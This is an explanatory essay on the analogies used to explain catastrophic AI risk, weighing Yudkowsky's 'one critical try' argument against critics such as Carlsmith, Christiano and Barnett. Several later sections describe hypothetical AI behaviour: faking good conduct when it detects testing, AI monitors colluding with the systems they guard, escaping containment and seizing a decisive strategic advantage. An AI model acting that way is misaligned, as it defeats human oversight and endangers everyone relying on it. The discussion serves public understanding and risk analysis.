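# Analogies used to explain AI risk to the public: first-attempt failure, alien arrival and harmful instructions

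## The three comparisons and the ideas behind them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Some researchers, executives and campaigners think this chance is high enough to warrant action now. The risk is hard to explain because the machines that worry them most do not exist yet and most of their listeners have no technical training, so they use analogies. Three appear often in books, interviews and talks. The first is that complex projects tend to fail on the first attempt. The second compares superhuman AI to the arrival of an advanced alien civilisation. The third is that even a machine that obeys can be given a terrible order, by mistake or on purpose.

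### How speakers put them

The argument behind the comparison with first attempts is that hardly anything complicated works the first time, and that engineers got good at rockets and reactors by watching early ones fail. With a machine cleverer than all of us, the first bad failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to build a second version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports their view that keeping a superhuman AI under control would be like the most difficult of space missions, but harder. The comparison combines two claims, that new things usually go wrong and that this time nobody gets another try, and a listener can accept either without the other.

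In the alien analogy, a speaker asks the audience to imagine that a far more advanced civilisation has sent word that it will land in a few decades. The speaker argues that we would surely prepare, yet we carry on as usual while AI companies work to bring about a similar arrival. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a textbook used around the world, told the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) as an email that humanity answers with an out-of-office reply, according to a profile of him in Time. An earlier version appeared in a 2014 article for The Independent, which Russell signed with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

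The comparison about instructions starts from a machine that does exactly what its owner says, so its safety depends on the order. A badly worded order produces what the owner asked for instead of what they wanted, and somebody who wants harm can ask for it. In a classic version of the idea, the mathematician Norbert Wiener likened automatic machinery to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally (*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960). His tales are about mistakes, but speakers today often include deliberately harmful orders, a different danger, in the same warning.

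### What kind of machine they are talking about

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If a payroll program pays everyone twice, a programmer can look for the faulty line and change it. Training is another way to get a machine to do something, and Wiener's article contains an early example simple enough to follow.

By 1960 IBM had machines that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scored each possible move by a fixed formula, which gave a numerical weight to factors such as pieces gained and their mobility, and played the move with the highest score. A learning machine also stopped playing from time to time to review the record of past games. It worked out which weights would best have matched the games that ended in a win, then used those weights when it resumed play. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a machine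 was markedly better at checkers than the person who had programmed it.

Modern systems apply the same idea on a much larger scale. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that a model begins as billions of numbers, called weights, with random values, so its output is useless. An automated process then gives the model an input, checks the output, and adjusts each weight slightly according to whether it made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become reliably good. The designer of the checkers machine had picked the factors himself, so he knew what each weight stood for. Nobody picks them for a modern model, and when it misbehaves there is no faulty line of code to find.

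This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AI instead of engineering it, much as a gardener supplies water, soil and sunlight without needing to know about photosynthesis. They add that biologists would struggle to work out a person's behaviour from a string of DNA, and that AI engineers know even less about how a model's weights produce its behaviour. The gardener analogy describes the training process fairly well, but it is less accurate about the state of knowledge, since researchers do examine trained models and have had some success in working out what particular parts do.

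A language model learns from text in this way, first by predicting the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of writing. Developers then train it further on judgements of its answers, so that it gives answers people approve of. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that approval is a measure of outward behaviour. They point out that natural selection favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, but it worked through a taste for sugar, and people with that taste went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Training for approval might likewise give a model a tendency that matches its makers' wishes during training but conflicts with them once the model has more power over its surroundings. Whether this would happen, and how badly, is among the most disputed questions in the field.

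An AI agent is a system that acts as well as answers. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell gave the textbook definition of an agent as anything that acts on what it has perceived. It might perceive through a camera or a keyboard, and act by displaying text, turning a steering wheel or firing a tank shell. The word now mostly refers to a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It receives a goal, takes a step, checks the result, and takes another. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reports that even answering in a browser window may now involve planning research, searching, recovering from errors and writing up the results. Its author also had an AI modify a computer game and found nothing to correct. This matters for the comparisons because an agent can cause harm directly, while a bad answer does harm only if somebody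 acts on it.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the ways things go wrong

Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research. A system that beats every human at only one task, as chess programs have for decades, does not qualify. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the leading AI companies openly aim for something a little short of superintelligence, an AI general enough to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social occasion.

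Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger can begin before superintelligence. In a fictional scenario in their book, the AI that defeats humanity is about as clever as a moderately gifted genius. It wins through other advantages, which AI Frontiers lists. It can copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes some 20 years to produce, and the copies can work towards one goal, think fast and never need rest. So an argument that describes AI as "smarter than us" may require only a large number of fast, tireless minds rather than a better one.

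People use "alignment" in two senses. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) described the problem as aligning AI with the goals of its operators. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, written for students about the 2025 book, describes it as aligning AI with the interests of humans. The two senses are much the same when the operator is kind and sensible, but an AI that faithfully pursues a murderous operator's goals is perfectly aligned in the first sense and disastrously misaligned in the second. A claim that somebody has "solved alignment" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sense is intended.

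Other writers define success by its results. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets the goals of avoiding a loss of control and still gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI. The second goal is needed because anyone could meet the first by never building a superintelligence.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Misuse means that a person deliberately instructs an AI system to do harm. Specification failure lies between the two. It means that a system does what its instructions or rewards literally called for, but not what anyone wanted. For example, an AI system running a power grid might black out a city in winter. This is misuse if a saboteur told it to. It is a specification failure if the grid company told it to cut costs and it stopped supplying power because that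 was cheapest. If engineers then try to restore the power and the system keeps them out, they have lost control.

People left in the dark might not care whether the order was malicious or badly worded, but the remedies differ. Vetting users can guard against saboteurs, but an honest manager can still give a badly worded order, so orders also need careful wording. The 2014 article in The Independent similarly distinguished the short term, when the effects of AI depend on who controls it, from the long term, when they depend on whether anyone can control it. The categories can also overlap. Wiener worried most about machines that work faster than their owners can follow, because the owners may learn that an order was a mistake only after the machine has carried it out.

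### Which question each comparison bears on

With these terms in hand, it becomes easier to see that the three comparisons are about different things.

| Comparison | Question it bears on | What would weaken the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | Can people make advanced AI safe in time? | A good record of new, complex projects working at once, or a way to recover from the first serious failure |
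| Alien arrival | Should people prepare now, and could they cope with a stronger mind? | Evidence that AI will stay close to human ways of thinking, or within human power to check |
| Instructions | Is obedience enough? | Systems that reliably grasp what was meant and turn down harmful orders |

One comparison can therefore fail while the others hold. Evidence that complicated projects quite often succeed at the first attempt would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, but a terrorist with an obedient AI would be just as dangerous. AI might also turn out to be much less foreign than an alien visitor, since it learns from human writing. Yudkowsky argues that his warning would still apply. His 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares trusting a superintelligence because of tests on weaker systems to choosing a city's dictator based on how he behaved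 as a boy. A footnote adds that the point holds even if the boy isn't an alien. Yudkowsky does think AI is alien, but he kept that out of the main argument because he expected objectors to seize on it.

The three warnings are not entirely independent, because all of them become more serious as AI becomes more capable. If progress stalled well short of superintelligence, the comparisons with first attempts and with aliens would lose most of their relevance. The comparison about instructions would lose less, since Wiener was already giving that warning when the best machines played strong checkers and passable chess.

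The three comparisons are also in some tension, which speakers seldom mention. The alien has purposes of its own, while the machine in Wiener's tales has none beyond the order it received. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence, unlike a literal-minded genie, to understand perfectly well what people want; he says in the same essay that the trouble lies in what it would prefer. An audience that hears all three comparisons in one talk might reasonably ask whether to expect a machine that obeys too well or one that does not obey at all. Either could happen, in different systems or in the same system at different stages. Wiener himself doubted that obedience would last as machines improved: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." A speaker who wants to be understood should probably say which machine they mean.

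### Soundness and persuasive effect

Each comparison can be judged on its soundness and its persuasive effect. It is sound if the familiar case resembles AI in the respects that matter to the conclusion, and if the conclusion then follows. It is persuasive if people who hear it change what they believe or what they are willing to do. A comparison can be sound without persuading anyone, and a vivid image can help an unsound one persuade many people.

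Soundness and persuasive effect require different evidence. To assess soundness, one can analyse the concepts, count how often comparable projects failed, work through thought experiments, and examine what AI systems have done in tests and real incidents. Measuring persuasive effect requires experiments in which only some people read or hear the comparison, together with surveys of what the public believed beforehand. A survey in which most people found the alien story convincing would be evidence about people but not about AI, and a long list of lost spacecraft cannot show whether anyone in the audience cares about spacecraft. Real incidents with AI systems are unusual because they can be both evidence about the machines and news that changes opinion.

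People who use these comparisons are badly placed to judge separately whether a comparison is accurate and whether it persuades. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the Yudkowsky and Soares book describes two camps among people who worry about AI. The moderates think a cautious message preserves opportunities in universities, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedging and might respond to a blunt case. Each camp sincerely believes its own message and also thinks that message is better public relations. One of them may be right, but a person's confidence that an argument will persuade others is weak evidence when that person already accepts it.

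Yudkowsky's experience shows how little a speaker can learn from an audience's reactions. He reports in the 2026 essay that members of Congress, their staff and national security professionals often understand at once what he means by having only one shot. Many people who work on AI safety misunderstand him almost every time, which he attributes to their motives. It could equally be that these specialists see a difficulty in the argument that newcomers miss, or that the newcomers were only being polite. He suggests "the Irretrievability Problem" as a name that would be harder to misunderstand, but says he has not yet tried it on anyone.

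## Whether an analogy can support a claim about AI

An analogy can help people understand a claim without giving them any reason to believe it. To give them a reason, it has to work as an argument, usually of this form: a familiar case (the source) shares features A and B with an unfamiliar case (the target), and the source also has feature C, so the target probably has C too.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have living things too. The premises do not guarantee the conclusion, and later philosophers disagreed about how far they support it. Paul Bartha writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) that Stebbing found the argument suggestive because it claimed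 so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

Bartha also separates two meanings of "plausible". It can mean that a claim has some degree of probability, or only that the claim is worth investigating further. Darwin seems to have meant something close to the second when he wrote that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants made natural selection very slightly probable, and that he would therefore test it against the facts. A speaker who compares AI to an alien may likewise mean only that the danger is worth investigating, while the audience hears that it is likely.

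### What makes an analogy strong

Mill thought that every resemblance makes an analogy's conclusion a little more probable unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant, and textbooks still advise readers to count similarities. A counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows how counting can fail. Having the same colour as another swan works logically like having the same length as another line. Everything matches itself, matching runs both ways, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but we shouldn't infer that lines of one length do, because these similarities have nothing to do with why swans gather.

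Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out analogies in two columns, one for the source and one for the target, so that similarities run across the page and causes run down it. In 1966 she argued that in a good analogy, the features the two cases share must be causally related, in the source, to the feature we want to infer in the target. The target must also not be known to lack anything essential to the source. Physicists had drawn on the flow of fluids to understand how heat spreads, but on Hesse's account that analogy became unacceptable once they found that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, can change. Her third condition, that the two cases share observable properties, would rule out the analogies common in mathematics.

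Bartha thinks that the conditions about causes and essential differences are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its crooked path and its power to melt metal, and predicted that pointed rods would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause that connected the 12 properties to this attraction, only that they went together. Bartha's looser test requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and C, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to block it.

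An analogy's support for a claim depends on how the features being compared affect the conclusion, so a closer match does not always give stronger support. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold works against life, so life was more likely on ancient Mars.

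With AI, the hard part is showing that the connection would hold in the target, because nobody can inspect a superintelligence for critical differences. This problem is common, since people typically argue by analogy about things they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, as Easwaran notes in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*.

### A trial run: AI as electricity

The slogan "AI is the new electricity" is a useful practice example because it is not a warning. Nobody can test it until someone draws a conclusion from it, and some conclusions hold up better than others.

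Suppose someone uses an analogy with electricity to argue that AI will spread to most industries and that most firms will rent it from large suppliers. Electricity spread in this way because one supply could run lamps, looms and lifts, and because after about 1900 central power stations sold power more cheaply than a factory could generate it. Similarly, a single AI model can draft contracts and write code, and the hardware costs so much that many firms rent it. But models vary in quality, while current is the same whichever power station it comes from. AI also travels over existing data networks, whereas electricity needed a new network of cables. Neither difference blocks the conclusion, and the second suggests that AI will spread faster. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) takes from Hesse the point that a known difference can be a basis for new hypotheses, just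 as a similarity can.

Suppose someone argues that engineers will make AI safe with standards and the equivalent of fuses, as they did with electricity. Those measures worked because engineers understood how current behaves and because current has no goals. Engineers cannot predict a model's behaviour from its weights in the same way, and an AI agent pursues a goal through many steps. Neither condition holds for AI, so the analogy does not support this conclusion. AI might still turn out to be safe, but that claim would need a different argument.

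A third person might say that electrification caused little alarm about mass unemployment, so AI should not either. But in factories, electric motors mostly replaced other machines, such as steam engines, while AI can do some of the thinking that people are paid for. The first Industrial Revolution, in which many labourers lost their work, is a closer match on this point. Whether the comparison with electricity is useful therefore depends on what somebody wants to infer from it.

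### Barnett's case against analogies

In January 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued that people should largely stop relying on analogies when they discuss AI risk. He gave ten examples, including a remark by Russell about aliens and one by Wiener about the sorcerer's apprentice.

Barnett distinguished three uses of an analogy: explaining an unfamiliar concept, evoking a mental picture, and serving as one case in a reference class, the set of past cases from which people estimate how likely an outcome is. He did not object to the first two in themselves, but he complained that speakers often intend them as arguments and listeners often take them that way. Listeners then come away with a detailed idea of how future AI will behave, although nobody has given a credible model of why it would. Barnett thought a case in a reference class could count as evidence, but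 only weak evidence until somebody had searched for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke the wrong image.

Barnett also accused speakers of picking comparisons that suit them. In a podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be cute and well raised, but as an adult it could still tear its owner's face off. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid, and suggested that a retriever would have undermined her point. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is logically possible, but did not think it shows misalignment is likely.

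His other example was the comparison with evolution, which is the basis of Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the taste for sugar. Barnett asked why speakers do not compare training to how one person learns over a lifetime. He cited Quintin Pope, who argues that ancient and modern humans are more like separate training runs than one system trained in one environment and then moved to another, because each person learns afresh from their own surroundings. If Pope is right, the taste for sugar is a weaker parallel than it looks.

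Barnett also saw a double standard. People who worry about AI readily explain what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or Google Maps, and he wanted them to examine their own comparisons just as strictly.

### The replies, and what survives them

Some readers replied that most people need something concrete, and that anyone who gave up analogies would lose the public argument. One challenged Barnett to produce a short, vivid message without an analogy, and doubted that it was possible. These readers may well be right, but their point is about whether analogies persuade people, not whether the analogies are sound.

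A more damaging reply was that Barnett had used comparisons himself. He had sketched a future in which AI systems are born into human society, and had called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One critic said that this sketch reassures readers by making AI sound like children. Another said that even the word "straightforward" relies on an image of straight lines as the simpler and safer guess. The first critic added that an explicit analogy is easier to challenge because everybody can see what it assumes. Ordinary wording can introduce a comparison without readers noticing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says" invites readers to imagine a speaker with intentions.

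Barnett answered, correctly, that he had offered the sketch as a picture, not an argument. But the objection still weakens his advice. Superintelligence does not exist, so every forecast about it starts from something else, such as animals, earlier technologies or today's language models. Today's models are the most natural starting point, but another reader thought this made them riskier to reason from, because people easily assume that familiar patterns will continue.

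Somebody else proposed that speakers give analogies in pairs, describing AI with one comparison, then with a plausible rival, and saying where between the two AI probably falls. Cotra's interviewer had raised a rival comparison, to a tool like Google Maps. Barnett objected that well-informed optimists do not think of AI that way. He had a point, since pairing is fair only if the rival is one that a serious opponent would choose.

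The chimpanzee and the retriever make a better pair. One reader argued that the retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett replied that people don't generally breed chimpanzees for their behaviour, whereas training does select AI systems for good behaviour. Bartha's test helps to locate the disagreement. Retrievers are gentle largely because breeders chose gentle parents for many generations. A chimpanzee raised in a house grows up dangerous because upbringing does little to change its inherited strength and temperament. So the dispute is over whether training an AI is more like breeding or upbringing. Training alters the system's weights, which favours Barnett. On the other hand, a sufficiently capable AI might know it was being observed and behave accordingly, which breeders never had to worry about with puppies.

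Barnett's charge that these analogies are chosen selectively still holds, as does his warning that a vivid picture is not evidence. But his claim that they establish almost nothing of importance about real AI is too strong. An argument can show that a possibility deserves investigation, which is more than showing that it is logically possible and less than showing that it is probable. Analogies have a good record of doing this. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives an example from AI. Early psychologists' work on learning from rewards influenced a family of learning algorithms, and neuroscientists later used those algorithms to explain what dopamine neurons do.

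Barnett's advice to give direct arguments instead is good where such arguments exist, but the two methods are more alike than he suggests. Anyone who applies Bartha's test to an analogy has to say what causes C in the source and why the same cause would operate in AI, which is a direct argument. The philosopher John Norton goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and holds that only facts about the two cases support the conclusion. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from points of light there because light and shadow behave on the moon as they do on Earth.

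### Analogies in law and policy

Courts and governments sometimes have to act on an analogy before anyone has settled whether it holds. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including alien, brain, tool, judge, weapon and the new electricity. He describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs called image generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Others answered that the generators keep no such copies and are more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of an artwork. The companies seem to have infringed copyright if the collage comparison is right, but not if the inspector comparison is.

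It seems that the collage metaphor can be wrong, because the plaintiffs' conclusion depends on whether a program stores copies, which is a question of fact. Maas, by contrast, holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

Specialists in AI governance often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that a bomb is one kind of weapon while AI has uses across the economy, and that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not need a close resemblance. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to make bold proposals respectable, or to identify mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early proposal to put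 atomic energy under international control, as an attempt to cement American dominance. Some researchers conclude that rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead.

The warning rests on a resemblance between governments rather than technologies. It does fairly well on Bartha's test, since distrust of a rival's lead has little to do with uranium. But it is a single case, and Hatz passes on the caution that nobody can rerun history to see what a different plan would have achieved.

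According to *Regulating AI* (2026), many legislative committee reports in US states used inconsistent metaphors for AI instead of precise definitions. A committee that thinks of AI as another internet will tend towards open standards and consumer rights, as in the debates over net neutrality. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) criticises treating AI as just another tool, because this leads policymakers to rely on gradual safeguards and on liability after the harm has happened.

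The effect of such comparisons on policy is harder to establish. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, complains that researchers define a "frame" in conflicting ways and often invent categories for each study, which makes their results difficult to compare. He proposes a standard list of 49 frames, which he derived from a database of 685 metaphors and checked against 82 earlier studies.

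## The argument that humanity gets only one try

People who say that complex projects tend to fail the first time are usually summarising a longer argument. Yudkowsky is its best-known advocate, and his version goes roughly like this:

1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to defeat humanity.
2. Until then, people can test their safety methods only on systems that cannot.
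3. Conditions after that point will differ from conditions in the tests, in ways that affect whether the methods work.
4. If the methods fail after that point, nobody will be able to correct the failure.
5. New and poorly understood undertakings rarely work the first time.

It follows that the methods will probably fail when people most need them, and that nobody will get to try again.

The first critical try is the first time people could not survive an alignment failure and correct it. "Alignment" here is a modest standard. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one enormous, useful task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

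Premises 1 and 4 explain why failure would be so bad. Premises 2 and 3 explain why people would still be making a first attempt after years of work on weaker AI. Only premise 5 is about how often first attempts fail.

### From a list of dangers to a rocket

Yudkowsky set out most of this argument in June 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work. He gave several examples of an AI dangerous enough for the argument to apply. One could design microscopic machinery, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. He accepted that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems first, but he thought most of the danger came from the lack of second chances. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, he wrote, they would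 find out within a century which ideas worked.

The list also contains an argument for premise 3. A clever enough AI might behave well in order to deceive the people testing it, and weaker systems may not be capable of this. Yudkowsky guessed, for lack of better information, that this problem would appear about midway through the sequence of alignment problems. In that case, roughly half of the problems would first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive their testers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on stronger systems. The figure of one half is only an illustration, because it rests on Yudkowsky's guess.

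SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up before reaching orbit on its first full test flight in April 2023. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that someone whose most powerful rocket did not reach orbit and land safely on its first flight might be great at running a rocket company, but was not qualified to run an AGI company. He added that no other human was qualified either.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, agreed that Elon Musk should not run an AGI company but thought the comparison failed. Musk's plans did not depend on a perfect first flight, because a rocket company can learn from an explosion and build another rocket. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, objected that the trade-off between risks was totally different in the two cases.

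Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to criticise SpaceX. He said Musk could not have made the first flight perfect and should not have tried. He argued that if humans were a species that could build a superintelligence in a hurry and have it work the first time, they would find rockets easy, and Starship would not have exploded. He conceded that if Graham had misread him, he had failed as a writer.

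The problem with this reply is that SpaceX was not trying for a perfect first flight, so the explosion shows little about whether it could have managed one. One critic assumed, for the sake of argument, that launching a rocket safely the first time is exactly as hard as deploying a powerful AI safely the first time. On that assumption, the critic argued, the explosion suggests that avoiding every failure would have cost SpaceX more, perhaps 1 or 10 percent more. If safe AI also cost 10 percent extra, companies could pay it. A tenfold increase would be a hard political problem, but the launch gave no evidence of an increase that large. The critic suspected that Yudkowsky was relying on a separate belief that alignment is far harder than rocketry.

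Another critic argued that capable people take on harder and harder work until they sometimes fail, so their failures do not show what they could do if they had to succeed. Someone replied that a trapeze artist without a net does not attempt tricks he will miss half the time. SpaceX, however, reportedly launched without the launch pad it had planned because nobody wanted to wait for it, so the episode is better evidence about haste than about the limits of human engineering.

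### The Maginot Line

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky discussed three cases in which people badly wanted to succeed and had no second chance: the spacecraft Viking 1 and Mars Observer, and the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929.

The French had learned from the First World War. Their forts had air conditioning and underground railways to protect supplies. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because commanders calculated that an invader would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, enough time for France to move troops into position. In May 1940 the German army cut through the forest quickly while its aircraft kept French bombers away, and France fell, with no way to go back to 1929 and extend the forts.

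Yudkowsky then imagines French officials in 1929 who deny that they have only one chance. They say there will be many clashes with German soldiers, and France won't be defeated when one French soldier falls. He calls this a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. An army can survive losing a skirmish, but it does not follow that a country can survive losing a war. Similarly, a start-up can redesign its shoe many times, but it gets one chance to become a profitable shoe company before the money runs out.

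He is arguing against people who say that AI companies release many models and fix the faults in each. He is right that a run of survivable failures does not prove the next one will be survivable. But a company that has redesigned its shoe 20 times has probably improved its chances of staying in business. The fallacy of composition is a reason to reject the claim that humanity has many tries, but it does not show that people learn little from the small tries.

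The imagined officials also say that an invasion will be gradual, with one battalion crossing the border after another. Yudkowsky answers that France would still have no time between battalions to rebuild the line. One reader of the essay pointed out that this depends on how quickly the threat advances compared with how quickly defenders can respond. Forts take years to build and an army crosses a forest in days, so the gradual pace did not help France. If dangerous AI took years to develop and governments could ban the training of new models within months, a gradual pace would help a good deal. The fall of France is not evidence of which case AI will resemble.

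Readers also corrected the history. One, citing military historians, wrote that French planners had meant the Maginot Line to push any German attack into Belgium, where the two armies would fight one decisive battle. The line did this, and the French army then lost the battle. Yudkowsky answered that the high command had dismissed war games that showed the danger in the Ardennes. His critic agreed that the correction did not damage the main argument, and it probably doesn't, since France also had only one chance at the battle.

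One reader made the more awkward observation that Germany also had only one try, and won. Each side in a war needs only to blunder less than the other, so a side with a single try can still have roughly even odds. The reader shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI but thought it had to rest on how hard the problem is and how far the tests differ from the real situation. Someone else asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try. Others thought it might get several if people failed to notice the early ones.

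### Trusting someone with a billion dollars

An everyday example best illustrates Yudkowsky's argument for premise 3. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion. Without becoming any cleverer, the same person can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing and that a billion might be.

This comparison fits AI better than a rocket does, because a rocket cannot behave well in tests in order to get launched. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which runs war games about advanced AI, developed the point in a comment under the essay. He asked readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable called "is_test", which equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Many of the program's other calculations depend on this variable, and nobody can read the code. Engineers could run any number of successful tests and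 still know little about how the capsule would behave with astronauts aboard. An AI that can tell whether it is being tested or has real power might pose the same problem, even if nobody designed it that way.

The example has two weaknesses. First, it shows that good behaviour with ten dollars is poor evidence of honesty, but not that the person is a thief. Second, people do learn to trust others with large sums, usually by increasing the amount in steps. This works partly because auditors can inspect the books at every step and courts can recover stolen money. Whether it could work with AI depends on whether people can look inside the system and remain strong enough to take back the power they gave it.

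### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith examined the phrase in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) and pointed out that almost any act can be a critical try. When he takes a sip from a new bottle of water, he is betting his life that nobody has poisoned it, and he won't be able to learn from a mistake. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try for the whole species if there is any chance it could set off an eruption. Neither case is worrying, because failure is very unlikely.

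The lack of a second chance is frightening only when failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer situations that are similar enough. He thinks the core of the worry is that this kind of practice won't be possible with AI. That claim needs its own defence, because having only one chance does not rule out practising beforehand.

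Carlsmith also questions the idea that people must "get it right" through skill. Suppose scientists think an experiment has a 10 percent chance of setting off the volcano. The experiment may be safe however they carry it out, even though they don't know this. AI might be similar if training does not tend to produce systems that fake good behaviour to gain power later. Carlsmith does not find this reassuring, because going ahead despite an apparently large risk of disaster is reckless even if the danger turns out not to exist.

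For Carlsmith, a critical try begins when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they would succeed if they tried to take control from humanity. From then on, people are safe only if the systems choose not to try. He distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage.

| Type of advantage | Example | Carlsmith's view of whether people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI copies and improves itself until it can take over alone | They can, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to any single system |
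| Coordination | AIs that guard computer networks join the AIs they were guarding against | Harder, but people could delay it by relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs and by stopping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | A war breaks out, and many AIs separately grab power within days | Harder still, because the AIs need no contact with one another |
| Long-term correlation | AIs escape in different countries, months apart, until people can no longer contain them | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to notice each escape and recover |

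To stop a superintelligent hacker from taking over alone, people might need a superintelligent system to defend their networks. But the more such systems they rely on, the more power those systems would have if they all acted together. Carlsmith still thinks it is worth trying to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over. The AIs might have no private way to plan together, and some of the defences could be tools with no goals of their own.

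Yudkowsky has little faith in setting AIs to watch each other. He argues that if nobody knows how to align any of them, they will be clever enough to strike a bargain that benefits them all but need not spare humanity. Carlsmith's disagreement with him is partly about how capable the systems are. Carlsmith also thinks it would be difficult to prevent coordination among highly superintelligent AIs, but he considers preventing it a useful line of defence against AIs only somewhat beyond human ability.

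This analysis makes the single moment in premise 1 look less definite. Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt has some probability of success, so the danger may have no clear starting point and may instead grow across a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. People might not know when a critical try was happening, and surviving one would not rule out another. A reader added that humans could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage, if organisations that kept people in charge lost out to those that did not.

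### How much the earlier tries teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the best-known objection in 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky often confuses this with a claim Christiano rejected, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

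Yudkowsky replies in the 2026 essay that this misrepresents his view. He claims that what people learn from earlier AIs will not be enough, and has never held that they should ignore those AIs and work everything out from theory. France had learned a great deal from the First World War, but some of what its generals had learned was wrong and made them confident in a bad plan. One of his defenders compared the misunderstanding to a conversation in which Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings this month to pay the rent, and Bob tells her she is underrating how useful income is for paying rent.

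Another reader checked the 2022 list to see who was right. It does say that people can gather information from weaker systems, but it is extremely negative about how useful that information would be. The reader concluded that Christiano had mildly exaggerated, which seems fair.

A reply under the 2026 essay pointed out that once both sides agree that people will learn something, the dispute is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker AIs will transfer to stronger ones. The essay's comparisons cannot show how much will transfer.

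A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on what researchers learn from weaker systems. Suppose an AI system has ten hidden flaws, any one of which would be fatal, and work on weaker systems gives researchers an independent chance of catching each. If that chance is 50 percent, they catch all ten about once in a thousand times. At 90 percent, they catch all ten about 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent of the time. In all three cases the researchers learn a lot and get only one critical try, but the outcome ranges from near-certain disaster to probable success.

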